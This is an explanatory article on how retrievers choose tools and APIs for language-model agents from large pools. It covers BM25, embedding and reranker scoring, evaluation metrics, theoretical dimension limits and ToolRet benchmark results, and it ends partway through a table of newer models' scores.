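# Retrieving the right APIs from large tool pools for language-model agents

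## What a tool retriever does and how it is scored

A tool retriever is a program that searches a large collection of software functions and picks out the few that a language model needs for a given request. A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot look up a bug report or send a message. An agent is a language model that carries out such tasks over several steps by calling tools. Tools are functions that other software runs, and their results come back to the model as text. Most tools are APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another, and research on agents uses "tool" and "API" largely interchangeably.

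An agent can call only the tools whose definitions appear in its prompt. A developer with a dozen tools can include them all, but one with several thousand needs a retriever to rank them by how well they fit the request and pass the model a shortlist, often of five to twenty. The model then chooses which tools to call and fills in the details of each call. If the retriever leaves out a tool that the task needs, even a very capable model cannot call it.

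### From request to tool call

A tool definition is a short piece of structured text. Here is an invented but typical one:

```
{
  "name": "slack_post_message",
  "description": "Post a message to a Slack channel.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "channel_id": {"type": "string", "description": "ID of the channel"},
      "text": {"type": "string", "description": "Message to post"}
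    },
    "required": ["channel_id", "text"]
  }
}
```

The layout follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside software. Under MCP, a program called a server offers one or more tools. The agent's software sends the server a `tools/list` request to get the tools' definitions and a `tools/call` request to run a tool. Each definition must include a name and an input schema, but a description is optional. Names need to be unique only within one server, so an agent connected to two servers may find two different tools called `search`.

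A user at a company that tracks its bugs on GitHub and chats on Slack might ask an agent to "find the issue about the login bug and post it to the support channel". The retriever compares the request with every definition in the pool and returns, say, ten of them, including `github_search_issues`. The model writes a call to that tool with "login bug" as the search text. The agent's software runs the call and adds the result, an issue with its title and link, to the prompt. The model next needs `slack_post_message`, which requires a channel ID, but the request mentions only "the support channel". The model gets the ID by calling a third tool, `slack_list_channels`, and can then write the final call to post the message.

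That third tool is the hardest of the three to retrieve because nothing in the request's wording points to it. Such dependencies are common. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, examined 1,181 tools that their company, Arcade, had built for agents. They found that 504 need an identifier that only an earlier call can produce.

### Why pools are large, and what it costs to send them whole

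The oldest sources of large tool pools are public API marketplaces such as RapidAPI, where developers publish interfaces to weather data, sports results, shops and much else. MCP servers are newer and already more numerous. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covered 177,436 MCP tools on 19,388 servers. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, gathered listings from 17 marketplaces, removed duplicates, and extracted 1,328,233 tool definitions from the source code. The two counts cover very different numbers of servers, so the gap between them does not measure growth. A tool definition in a public repository may also have no users. Many of the tools duplicate one another. For example, Tang and colleagues found 18 that send an email through Gmail.

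Companies' internal catalogues are smaller but still too large to handle easily. In *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway*, Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026) describe a catalogue of more than 2,000 tools at the payments company PayPal. Arcade's public catalogue held 8,252 tools in September 2026.

Sending all the definitions is expensive because they are long. Models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes an agent connected to five MCP servers with 58 tools in total, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. PayPal's full catalogue came to 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token window. Arcade's came to 1.76 million, more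 than the context window of any model that Partee and colleagues evaluated.

The average length of a tool definition ranges from roughly 70 tokens at PayPal to about 210 at Arcade and about 950 in Anthropic's example, so the number of tools is only a rough guide to how many tokens their definitions use. At Arcade's average, definitions for the MCP tools that Tang and colleagues collected would total about 280 million tokens.

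An agent also sends its tool definitions again each time it calls the model. Over a session with 25 model calls, PayPal's catalogue would add 3.5 million input tokens, which would cost about 70 cents at the list price that Partee and colleagues give for gpt-5.6-luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model. Prompt caching would cut this to about 10 cents, because providers keep the unchanged beginning of a prompt in memory and charge about a tenth of the price for reading it again. But, as Saha and colleagues point out, caching frees no space in the context window, and the model still has to pick from the whole list.

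For pools of a few hundred tools, retrieval serves mainly to save tokens. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured two test pools, one with 456 APIs and the other with 257 tools, at roughly 65,000 and 59,000 tokens. Both fit in the context window of the model used, so an agent could receive every tool and avoid retrieval errors entirely. Pools of many thousands of tools are too large for this.

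### How BM25 scores a tool

BM25 is a formula from the search engines of the 1980s and 1990s that scores a text by the words it shares with a query. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, present its derivation from a probabilistic model of relevance. To score a tool definition, the program adds up one term for each word *w* of the request:

```
score = sum over w of  IDF(w) × f × (k1 + 1) / ( f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg) )

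IDF(w) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )
```

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the definition, *L* is the definition's length in words, and *Lavg* is the average length in the pool. *N* is the number of tools in the pool, and *n* is the number whose definitions contain the word. The constant k1 is usually about 1.2 to 2, and b is usually about 0.75.

The IDF factor gives rare words more weight. In a pool of 10,000 tools, a word that occurs in 50 definitions, as "issue" might, has an IDF of about 5.3, while a word that occurs in 9,000, as "the" might, has an IDF of 0.1. The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and adjusts for length. In a definition of average length, with k1 at 1.2, a second occurrence of a word raises its contribution by 37.5%, and further occurrences can never raise it above 2.2 times the value of the first. Long definitions are scored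 lower because they match more words by chance.

BM25 takes little compute and needs no neural network. An index built in advance lists the definitions that contain each word, so the program looks up only the words in the request instead of scanning the whole pool. Its weakness is that it ignores meaning. In the request about the login bug, "login" is probably a rare word, so a tool that logs users in may score highly even though the task doesn't need it. A definition that uses "tickets" where the user wrote "issue" scores nothing for that word. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, found that requests share fewer words with the tools that serve them than queries share with their targets in ordinary search benchmarks.

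### How an embedding retriever scores a tool

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. PayPal's system follows the usual procedure. For each tool, a program assembles a document from the tool's name, description and parameters and the name and description of its server. An OpenAI embedding model converts the document into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and a database stores the vector. The program does this before any request arrives and repeats it only when a tool changes.

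When a request comes in, the same model converts it into a vector too. The retriever then compares this vector with the stored ones by cosine similarity:

```
cos(q, t) = (q1×t1 + q2×t2 + ... + qn×tn) / (length of q × length of t)
```

The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each vector had two numbers instead of 3,072, a request at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a tool at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 to a tool at (−0.6, 0.8). The retriever sorts the tools by similarity and keeps the k most similar.

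Each request requires one pass of the embedding model over a short text, plus the search. For 8,252 tools, comparing every vector takes about 25 million multiplications, which a modern processor does very quickly. For 1.3 million tools it takes about 4 billion, and systems of that size usually use approximate nearest-neighbour search instead. PayPal's database uses a common method of this type, HNSW, which links each vector to some of its neighbours in a layered graph. The search starts in a sparse upper layer, follows links towards the request's vector, and drops to denser layers as it gets close. It examines only a small part of the pool, so it occasionally misses a tool that a full comparison would have found.

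Embeddings can match texts that use different words. One test request at PayPal was "send a Slack message to a channel", but the company has no Slack tools because its staff use Microsoft Teams. Saha and colleagues report that BM25 returned nothing, while the embedding search found `teams_send_message`. They attribute BM25's failure to the absence of "Slack" from the catalogue, though the BM25 formula should still have given some points to a definition containing "message" or "channel".

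The method also blurs other distinctions, because a single vector has to represent a tool's whole definition and the embedding model computes it before any request arrives. Tang and colleagues observed that embeddings separate topics better than operations, so `create_issue` and `delete_issue` lie close together even though an agent uses them for opposite purposes. Developers can reduce such errors by training the embedding model further on requests paired with the right and wrong tools.

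Because BM25 and embeddings make different mistakes, some systems run both and merge the rankings. PayPal's system uses reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a tool 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears in. A tool ranked 2nd in one list and 10th in the other gets 0.030 points, more than the 0.016 for a tool ranked 1st in one list and absent from the other.

### How a reranker scores a tool

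A reranker reorders the best candidates from a first search. The usual type, a cross-encoder, is a neural network that takes the request and one tool definition as a single text and outputs a score for how well they match. It can therefore relate individual words in the request to individual words in the definition, and detect, for example, that the user wants to find an issue but the tool deletes one. An embedding retriever can't compare words this way because it converts each text into a vector separately.

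A cross-encoder can't compute its scores in advance. The network has to run once for every pair of request and tool, so reranking 50 candidates takes 50 passes, and scoring the whole Arcade catalogue would take 8,252 for each request. A reranker is therefore applied only to the top results from a faster method, and it cannot restore a tool that the first search dropped. Arcade combines BM25, embeddings and a cross-encoder. Its ranking service takes a median of 131 milliseconds per request, and the reranking step has a median of 62 milliseconds.

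A general-purpose language model can also rerank the candidates by reading a list of them and writing out a better order. This takes even more computation. Shi and colleagues report an average of about 175 tokens per tool definition in their benchmark's pool. At that length, a list of 20 candidates adds about 3,500 input tokens to each request.

### The ToolBench data

Much of the research on tool retrieval uses ToolBench, a dataset built from RapidAPI and introduced in *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 53,190 APIs, discarded those that were broken or unreliable, and kept 16,464, which belong to 3,451 products in 49 categories. (The paper calls each product a "tool", and a tool may include several APIs.) They then sampled a few APIs at a time and gave ChatGPT the documentation, along with three example requests written by human experts. ChatGPT wrote requests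 that the sampled APIs could serve and named the APIs relevant to each. This produced nearly 200,000 pairs of requests and APIs, divided into three types. G1 requests (87,413) involve a single product. G2 requests (84,815) are based on two to five products from the same RapidAPI category, such as finance. G3 requests (25,251) are based on two to five products from the same RapidAPI "collection", a finer grouping by shared purpose that may span several categories. This method yields a large dataset with little human labour, but ChatGPT wrote each request with the documentation in view, and people who need something done do not usually phrase it that way. ChatGPT also chose the correct answers from only the few APIs it was shown, not from all 16,464.

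### How researchers score a retriever

Researchers score a retriever on requests with known answers. The gold set of a request is the set of tools that the benchmark labels as correct for it. Suppose the gold set for the login-bug request is the three tools in the example, and a retriever ranks `github_search_issues` 1st, `slack_post_message` 3rd and `slack_list_channels` 12th. If the agent receives the top ten candidates, the four common metrics have the following values.

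| Metric | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@10 | 2 of the 3 gold tools are among the first ten | 0.67 |
| Completeness@10 | 1 if all gold tools are among the first ten, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Precision@10 | 2 of the ten candidates are gold tools | 0.20 |
| NDCG@10 | (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5) | 0.70 |

A benchmark's overall score is the average over its requests. The average completeness score is the share of requests for which the retriever found the entire gold set.

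NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, is higher when gold tools are nearer the top of the ranking. A gold tool at rank *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1) to the total, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. In the example, the gold tools in first and third place add up to 1.5, and the one in 12th place adds nothing because it is beyond the cutoff. A perfect ranking, with the gold tools in the first three places, would total 2.13, so NDCG@10 is 1.5/2.13, or 0.70. If the two retrieved tools had been 9th and 10th instead, NDCG@10 would have fallen to 0.28, while the other three metrics would have stayed the same. It is debatable how much this matters to an agent, since the model receives all ten definitions anyway.

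The number of gold tools for a request limits its precision. At k = 10, a request with three gold tools cannot score above 0.3, and a request with one cannot score above 0.1, so a low score may reflect the benchmark more than the retriever.

The gap between recall and completeness has more serious consequences. In the example, the retriever found two thirds of the tools the agent needed, but the agent still cannot post the message because it cannot look up the channel's ID. Zhang, and Partee and colleagues, favour completeness for this reason. Average recall can hide the problem. For example, two retrievers could both have a recall of 0.5 on a benchmark in which every request needs two tools. If one finds both tools for half of the requests and neither for the rest, half of the tasks can succeed. If the other finds exactly one tool every time, none can. The two metrics are identical for requests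 with a single gold tool, so a benchmark made up mostly of such requests is a poor guide to performance on longer tasks.

Completeness also depends on k. In the login-bug example, a shortlist of twelve would have raised completeness from 0 to 1 but added two definitions to the prompt.

All of these scores count only the tools in the gold set as correct, but a pool with many duplicates often contains other tools that would also work. If the second-ranked tool had been another server's version of `slack_list_channels`, the agent could have finished the job, but every number in the table would have been the same.

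## Mathematical limits on choosing a few tools from many

A few calculations show a retriever's limits before anyone tests it with an agent, but each rests on assumptions that real tool pools only partly meet.

### How many combinations a vector can represent

An embedding retriever with vectors of a fixed length can return only some combinations of tools as its top results, though longer vectors allow more combinations. Suppose each vector were a single number and a tool's score were the product of its number and the request's. Three tools with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 would then always rank in that order or its reverse, so no request could put the first and third above the second.

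Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated a minimum length. They assume that all vectors have length 1 and that every possible set of k items must be the top result for some request. They also require a gap: the lowest-scoring item in the set must beat the best item outside it by at least 2γ. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and d is the number of dimensions (the count of numbers in each vector), then:

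```
C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,   so   d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)
```

The proof counts how many request vectors fit into the space. Each set needs its own request vector, and the required gap forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around these vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Dividing the volume of the large ball by that of a small one gives an upper bound on the number of sets.

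Even for large tool pools, this bound is far below the 3,072 dimensions of PayPal's vectors. With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues describe as roughly standard for current models, Arcade's 8,252 tools need at least 17 dimensions for every set of five to be retrievable and 58 for every set of 20. The 1.3 million MCP tools that Tang and colleagues collected need at least 100 for every set of 20. Users also never ask for every combination. If each of the roughly 200,000 ToolBench requests needed a different set of the same size, the bound would be only six dimensions.

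The true requirement may be higher than these minimums. To estimate it, Weller and colleagues used no text and let an optimiser adjust the vectors directly until every pair of items was the top result for some request. For 100 items, this took more than 18 dimensions, whereas the formula gives 4. Their fitted curve, extended far beyond the sizes they tested, puts the limit at about 4 million items for 1,024 dimensions and 107 million for 3,072. Every tool pool described so far is below these limits, at least for requests that need two tools.

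Later work found that pool size matters even less. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, proved that 2k dimensions are enough for a pool of any size, or 2k + 1 with cosine similarity, if any gap between the scores of the chosen items and the rest is acceptable, however small. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, give a short construction with 2k + 1 dimensions. With the items numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, item *j* gets the vector (1, *j*, *j*², ..., *j*^2k). The request's vector holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and its score for item *j* is the polynomial's value at *j*. A polynomial of degree 2k can change sign 2k times, which is enough to make it positive at any k chosen items and negative at all the others.

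The gaps in this construction may be far too small to use. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) guarantee a gap of only about 10⁻²⁰ for pairs from 50,000 items, which rounding errors would hide. They also found that the widest possible gap requires on the order of k × log(n/k) dimensions. A pool ten times as large therefore needs only a fixed number of extra dimensions for each item in the set.

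The widest possible gap shrinks as the sets grow. According to the final abstract by Wang and colleagues, it is about 1/√k for sets of k items from a large pool, however many dimensions the vectors have. That is 0.71 for pairs and 0.22 for sets of 20. Weller and colleagues assume a gap of 0.2, which is impossible for sets of more than about 25 items. Their most alarming figures, such as 8,098 dimensions for sets of 1,000 items from a pool of 100 billion, are therefore based on a gap that no vectors could achieve.

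### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to show the problem in plain language. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?" Exactly two profiles answer each question. The answers all come from the same 46 people and cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs among them.

The embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall@100, while BM25 scored close to 100%. On a small version with only the 46 relevant profiles, even the best embedding model had a recall@2 below 60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the 46 profiles. BM25 succeeded because the questions and profiles shared words. Replacing the listed items with synonyms reduced its score on the small version by more than 89%, compared with 39% for an embedding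 model from the Qwen3 family.

A shortage of dimensions does not explain these failures. Weller and colleagues fitted the small version into 12 dimensions by adjusting vectors directly, and the construction above needs only five for the full version. They still attribute part of the problem to dimension, because models scored better when their vectors had more dimensions.

Training is a more likely explanation, but the results conflict. Weller and colleagues trained one embedding model on similar questions about other items, and its recall@10 rose only to 2.8%. S and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, on part of LIMIT and raised recall@10 on the remaining questions from about 1% to 40%. The same training lowered the model's recall@100 on MS MARCO, a standard web-search benchmark, from 63% to 38%.

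In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to compute the best vector they could find for each query. These vectors gave at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, while the vectors that trained models produced rarely gave more than 50%. Fine-tuned models fitted the training queries but worked poorly on new ones. On LIMIT, a larger Qwen3 model learned the training queries perfectly but had 7% recall on the rest. The results indicate that the main difficulty is turning a request into the right vector rather than the space available, though the researchers acknowledge that another training method might do better.

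LIMIT is also an odd model of a tool pool because its profiles list 48 mostly unrelated items, whereas a tool definition usually describes one function. A request that calls for unrelated tools is a closer parallel.

### One vector for several needs

Suppose an agent needs two tools whose vectors are at right angles, and the request's vector lies midway between them. A tool it doesn't need, but which touches on both tools' subjects, may lie at the same midpoint.

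| Item | Vector | Cosine with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Needed tool A | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Needed tool B | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| Distractor | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 |

The distractor scores higher than both needed tools. For the request about the login bug, the distractor might be a tool that turns on Slack alerts for new GitHub issues, which neither finds an issue nor posts a message. Each needed tool scores lower as a request combines more needs. If the m needs have equal weight and the needed tools' vectors are at right angles to each other, each needed tool's cosine with the request is 1/√m, or 0.58 for three tools and 0.41 for six.

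S and colleagues calculated the same effect for long documents. If a text's vector is the sum of 48 unrelated parts, a query for one part has a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with that vector. A tool whose definition lists many functions would likewise match a query for just one of them weakly.

A single distractor does little harm, because the needed tools still come second and third on the shortlist. Duplicates can do more harm by crowding out a needed tool. Suppose a request needs one email tool and one calendar tool, and the pool contains the 18 tools for sending Gmail that Tang and colleagues found. If the request's vector is 44 degrees from the email tools and 46 degrees from the calendar tool, all 18 email tools score about 0.72 and the calendar tool scores 0.69. A shortlist of ten would contain only email tools.

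None of this is inevitable, because Wang and colleagues proved that n vectors can be arranged so that the average of any k of them is closer to those k than to any other vector, using at most on the order of k² × log(n) dimensions. Their proof uses random vectors, which are nearly at right angles to one another in high dimensions, so the space around their averages is empty. However, real tool definitions cluster by topic, and a trained model does not necessarily place a request at the average of the tools it needs.

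One alternative is to keep several vectors for each text, usually one per token. For each vector in the request, a multi-vector retriever finds the closest vector in the definition, then adds up the similarities. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) that for some patterns of relevance a single vector would have to be exponentially long, while several vectors of moderate total size are enough. On LIMIT, S and colleagues got near-perfect recall from a fine-tuned multi-vector model. But each LIMIT query is for one item from a long list. When a request combines two needs, a distractor that touches on both can still match every part of it, so several vectors alone do not solve the midpoint problem. Splitting the request does solve it, because in the example a separate search for tool A gives that tool a cosine of 1 and the distractor only 0.71.

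### Why small errors add up over several tools

Even a retriever with high recall often misses at least one tool when a task needs many. If it finds each needed tool with probability r, and the errors are independent, it finds all m tools with probability r^m. At 90% recall per tool, it finds all the tools for a six-tool task only 53% of the time.

| Recall per tool | 2 tools | 3 tools | 6 tools | 10 tools |
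|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

To find all six tools 90% of the time, the retriever would need a recall of 98.3% for each.

In practice, the errors are not independent, partly because some requests are harder than others. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) ranked 50 candidates for each of 600 ToolBench requests that had a single correct tool. The correct tool came first for 272 requests and below 20th place for 136. If requests that need several tools vary as much, the misses will cluster in the hard ones, which raises completeness. For example, if recall per tool is 99% on half of the requests and 81% on the other half, the average is still 90%, but the retriever finds all six tools 61% of the time.

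Other effects lower the chance of finding every needed tool. The retriever returns a limited number of tools, so a request vector that favours one need can push out the tools for another, as in the email example. Some tools are also much harder to find than others, especially those that only look up an identifier for a later call. If five tools each have a recall of 98% and the sixth has 50%, the average is again 90%, but even with independent errors the retriever finds all six only 45% of the time.

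If a retriever has 90% recall for each of six tools, its completeness can be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how its errors overlap. Completeness is 40% if the retriever never misses more than one tool per request, and 90% if it always finds either all six or none.

### How much success is due to chance

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool even if a program fills it at random. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a score that corrects for this:

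```
Bits-over-Random = log2( observed success rate / random success rate )
```

A score of 0 bits means that the retriever does no better than a random draw of the same length, and each additional bit doubles its success rate relative to chance. With one correct tool in a pool of 5,000, a random shortlist of five contains it 0.1% of the time. A retriever that succeeds 60% of the time does so 600 times as often as chance, which scores 9.2 bits. A random shortlist of 100 contains the tool 2% of the time, so a retriever with 95% success at that length scores 5.6 bits.

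The retriever with 60% success gets the higher score even though it leaves the agent without the right tool eight times as often. Bits-over-Random doesn't account for how much harm a missing tool does compared with an unneeded one. Doubling a short list in a large pool roughly doubles random success, which lowers the score by about one bit. Observed success would also have to double to offset this, which is impossible once it exceeds 50%. Because the score is logarithmic, it also differs little between good retrievers. On MS MARCO, Repantis and colleagues compare BM25, with 85.7% recall@1000, to a neural system with 98.7%. The neural system misses about one-eleventh as many relevant results, but its score is only 0.20 bits higher.

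Repantis and colleagues apply the measure to the 58 tools in Anthropic's example and assume four are relevant to a task. They count a shortlist as a success if it contains at least one of the four. The table gives the highest possible score under that rule and, from the same formula, under a rule that requires all four.

| Shortlist length | Random chance of at least one | Highest score | Random chance of all four | Highest score |
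|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits | 0.001% | 16.4 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits | 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits | 100% | 0 bits |

*The 99% Success Paradox* says that even a perfect selector scores only about 0.02 bits, but this assumes k = 58, where the shortlist is the entire pool. The 0.02 comes from an approximation, and the exact value is zero because nothing has been left out. The score describes only the shortlist. The language model still reads the definitions and chooses among them, so the score does not support the conclusion, in a blog version of the paper, that the model is "essentially guessing".

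The rule of at least one correct tool makes sense when the four tools are interchangeable, such as four ways to send the same email. It works poorly for a task that needs all four. A shortlist with `github_search_issues` but no Slack tool would count as a complete success for the login-bug request, although the agent could not post anything. A random shortlist of 20 tools contains at least one of the four 83% of the time but all four only about 1% of the time, so the rule also makes random selection look better than it is. Repantis and colleagues describe versions that require at least m relevant items or use recall. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* also uses the score to train a program that varies the shortlist's length. Every test request in that paper has exactly one correct tool, so finding at least one correct tool means finding all of them.

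## Benchmark tests of general-purpose retrievers

A general-purpose retriever is one that has not been trained on tools, such as BM25 or an embedding model or reranker released for ordinary text search. Developers often start with one because it works on any tool pool immediately. The ToolRet benchmark, in which Shi and colleagues found that requests share few words with tools, tests such retrievers on 7,615 requests and a single pool of 43,215 tools.

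### How ToolRet was assembled

Shi and colleagues built ToolRet from more than 30 datasets released between August 2023 and December 2024. Most test whether a language model calls tools correctly, and they often give it only 10 to 20 preselected tools per request. ToolRet keeps their requests and correct answers but merges all the tools into one pool. The largest sources are ToolBench, with 1,100 requests and 13,862 tools, and ToolACE, with 1,000 requests and 16,072 tools. The smallest has 11 weather APIs.

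To remove near-duplicate requests, the researchers turned each request into a vector, clustered the vectors, and kept one random request from each cluster. They used as many clusters as the dataset had tools, so a dataset with 500 requests and 95 tools contributed 95 requests.

The benchmark has three kinds of tool, which differ mainly in how their definitions are written.

| Kind of tool | Requests | Tools | Form of the definition |
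|---|---|---|---|
| Web APIs | 4,916 | 36,978 | Structured JSON, as in the Slack example |
| Code functions | 1,749 | 3,794 | Program code, such as a function from the PyTorch library |
| Customized apps | 950 | 2,443 | Free-form prose |

The paper's summary swaps the last two request counts, apparently by mistake. The Gorilla, CRAFT and Toolink datasets, whose tools add up to exactly 3,794, have 1,749 requests in total.

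ToolRet's overall scores are unweighted averages of the scores for three kinds of tools, so web APIs count for only a third of the overall score even though they account for 65% of the requests.

### Scores on the request alone

In the main test, each retriever received only the request. Besides BM25, Shi and colleagues tested neural retrievers trained only on MS MARCO, such as the multi-vector model ColBERT, and embedding models trained on many kinds of search. These embedding models range from MiniLM, with 22 million parameters, to NV-Embed-v1, with 7.85 billion. They also tested rerankers, which reordered the candidates NV-Embed-v1 found. The table gives scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Its last column comes from a second test, which added an instruction to each request.

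| Retriever | Type | NDCG@10 | Completeness@10 | NDCG@10 with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Small embedding model | 16.3 | 16.2 | 25.5 |
| ColBERT | Multi-vector retriever | 19.5 | 18.7 | 23.8 |
| BM25 | Word matching | 22.3 | 22.2 | 36.5 |
| bge-large | Medium embedding model | 23.0 | 22.9 | 38.5 |
| e5-mistral-7b | Large embedding model | 26.1 | 25.8 | 39.0 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | Large embedding model | 33.8 | 32.1 | 42.7 |
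| monoT5 | Reranker | 28.9 | 28.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Language model as reranker | 30.8 | 31.0 | 38.8 |
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma | Reranker | 35.5 | 34.1 | 47.5 |

If an agent used NV-Embed-v1 to shortlist ten tools, the shortlist would lack at least one labelled tool for about two thirds of the requests, and for 77% of the web API requests. BM25, which needs no training, scored about as well as bge-large and better than ColBERT.

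Reranking helped little. The best reranker raised the NDCG of NV-Embed-v1's ranking by 1.7 points. monoT5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo moved correct tools down the list, lowering NDCG by 4.9 and 3.1 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current language models.

### Why the scores are low

Shi and colleagues offer two explanations: requests share few words with the definitions of the tools they need, and the models learned to find information rather than functions.

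Word overlap between queries and the texts they should retrieve averaged 0.06 for ToolRet, against 0.34 for MS MARCO and 0.27 for the retrieval tasks in MTEB, a standard collection of tests for embedding models. HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document, was also low at 0.11. These scores use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. ROUGE-L is a rough guide to what BM25 can use, because it ignores shared words that come in a different order and counts "the" as much as "Spotify".

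BM25 performed about as well as most embedding models, and only the largest clearly outperformed it. This suggests that a lack of shared words is not the main problem. If it were, embedding models should have done much better than BM25, because they can match synonyms.

A control experiment in the same paper points to another cause. When the retrievers searched only the tools from each request's own dataset, BM25 rose from 22.3 to 50.1 and NV-Embed-v1 from 33.8 to 59.7. The requests and the correct definitions were the same, so neither explanation accounts for the difference. Merging the datasets into one pool lowered NV-Embed-v1's score by about 26 points, nearly two fifths of the gap between its merged-pool score and a perfect score.

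Some of that loss comes from pool size alone, since a shortlist of ten from a pool of 11 weather APIs leaves out only one. The other datasets also add competing tools, some of which may serve the request well but are not in its gold set.

The second explanation, the shift from information to functions, has mixed support. Models that are better at ordinary search are usually better at finding tools too. Across the models, ToolRet scores had a correlation of 0.79 with scores on MTEB's retrieval tasks, so ordinary search ability statistically accounts for about 62% (0.79 squared) of the variation between models. But the shift could still lower every model's score, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall.

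Training a retriever on tool data did not guarantee a better result either. COLT, which other researchers had trained this way, scored 19.3, below BM25. But Shi and colleagues improved several embedding models by training them on more than 200,000 tool requests, which suggests that ordinary training leaves out something useful for retrieving tools. *AOEB*, a newer benchmark for the kinds of search that agents perform, is based on the view that general tests such as MTEB fit those uses poorly. The 0.79 correlation suggests that MTEB is still a reasonable way to narrow down the choice of model, though not to make the final choice.

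### Instructions written from the answers

Every retriever in the table scored higher when an instruction accompanied the request. BM25 gained 14.1 points, which put its score with the instruction above NV-Embed-v1's score without one. Shi and colleagues see these gains as a benefit of instructions and of models trained to follow them.

However, the instructions were written with the correct tools already known. Three experts wrote 100 examples, and GPT-4o wrote the rest from a prompt that contained the request and the full definitions of the correct tools. It was told to "implicitly highlight" the characteristics of those tools in about 20 words. Five reviewers then checked the results, including whether each instruction described the features of all the target tools, and rewrote the roughly 11% that fell short. The review therefore favoured instructions that revealed more about the correct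 tools.

One request is "What is 64277 times 38142?" Its instruction describes a "multiplication" task and tools that "compute the product of two numbers". None of those words occur in the request, but a calculator tool's definition is likely to contain them. In one of the experts' examples, the request is for a t-test, a common statistical test. The instruction adds that the tool should return "the t-statistic, p-value", a phrase taken from the correct tool's definition.

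Because BM25 only matches words, its whole gain must come from the added vocabulary. The four embedding models trained to follow instructions gained 12.5 points on average, less than BM25 did. NV-Embed-v1 gained 8.9 points, almost entirely on code functions and customized apps, while its score on web APIs rose only from 31.3 to 31.5. Weighting the three kinds of tool by their number of requests would reduce its overall gain to 5.4 points.

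A writer who had never seen the answers could also add useful words, so not all of the added vocabulary is a leak. *ToolDreamer* (Sengupta, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much such words help. It had GPT-4.1 read only the request and describe tools that might help. Adding these descriptions to the search raised BM25's NDCG@10 from 29.6 to 33.8, a gain of 4.2 points, when it searched only tools of the same kind as the correct ones. In ToolRet's test with the same restriction, the instructions raised BM25's score from 28.5 to 43.1, a gain of 14.6 points.

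By this comparison, about 10 of the 14.6 points depend on knowing the answer. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different language models and added different kinds of text. The scores without instructions are still the better guide for a developer, who can't describe the right tool before finding it.

### Embedding models of 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, ToolRet's public *Tool-Retrieval benchmark leaderboard* listed 20 retrievers, none of them from 2025 or 2026. Its scores differ slightly from the paper's. Without instructions, BM25 scores 21.8, NV-Embed-v1 35.5 and bge-reranker-v2-gemma 34.9 on the leaderboard, so the best reranker no longer improves on the NV-Embed-v1 ranking it reorders.

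Sengupta and colleagues tested newer models on ToolRet's requests, choosing them based on their rankings on leaderboards for ordinary search. They left out the instructions. Because each search covered only one of the three kinds of tool, the scores are higher than they would be on the full pool.

| Retriever | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| QZhou-Embedding | 25.3 | 33.0 |
| BM25 | 29.6 | 36.7 |
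| MiniLM | 30.0 | 39.0 |
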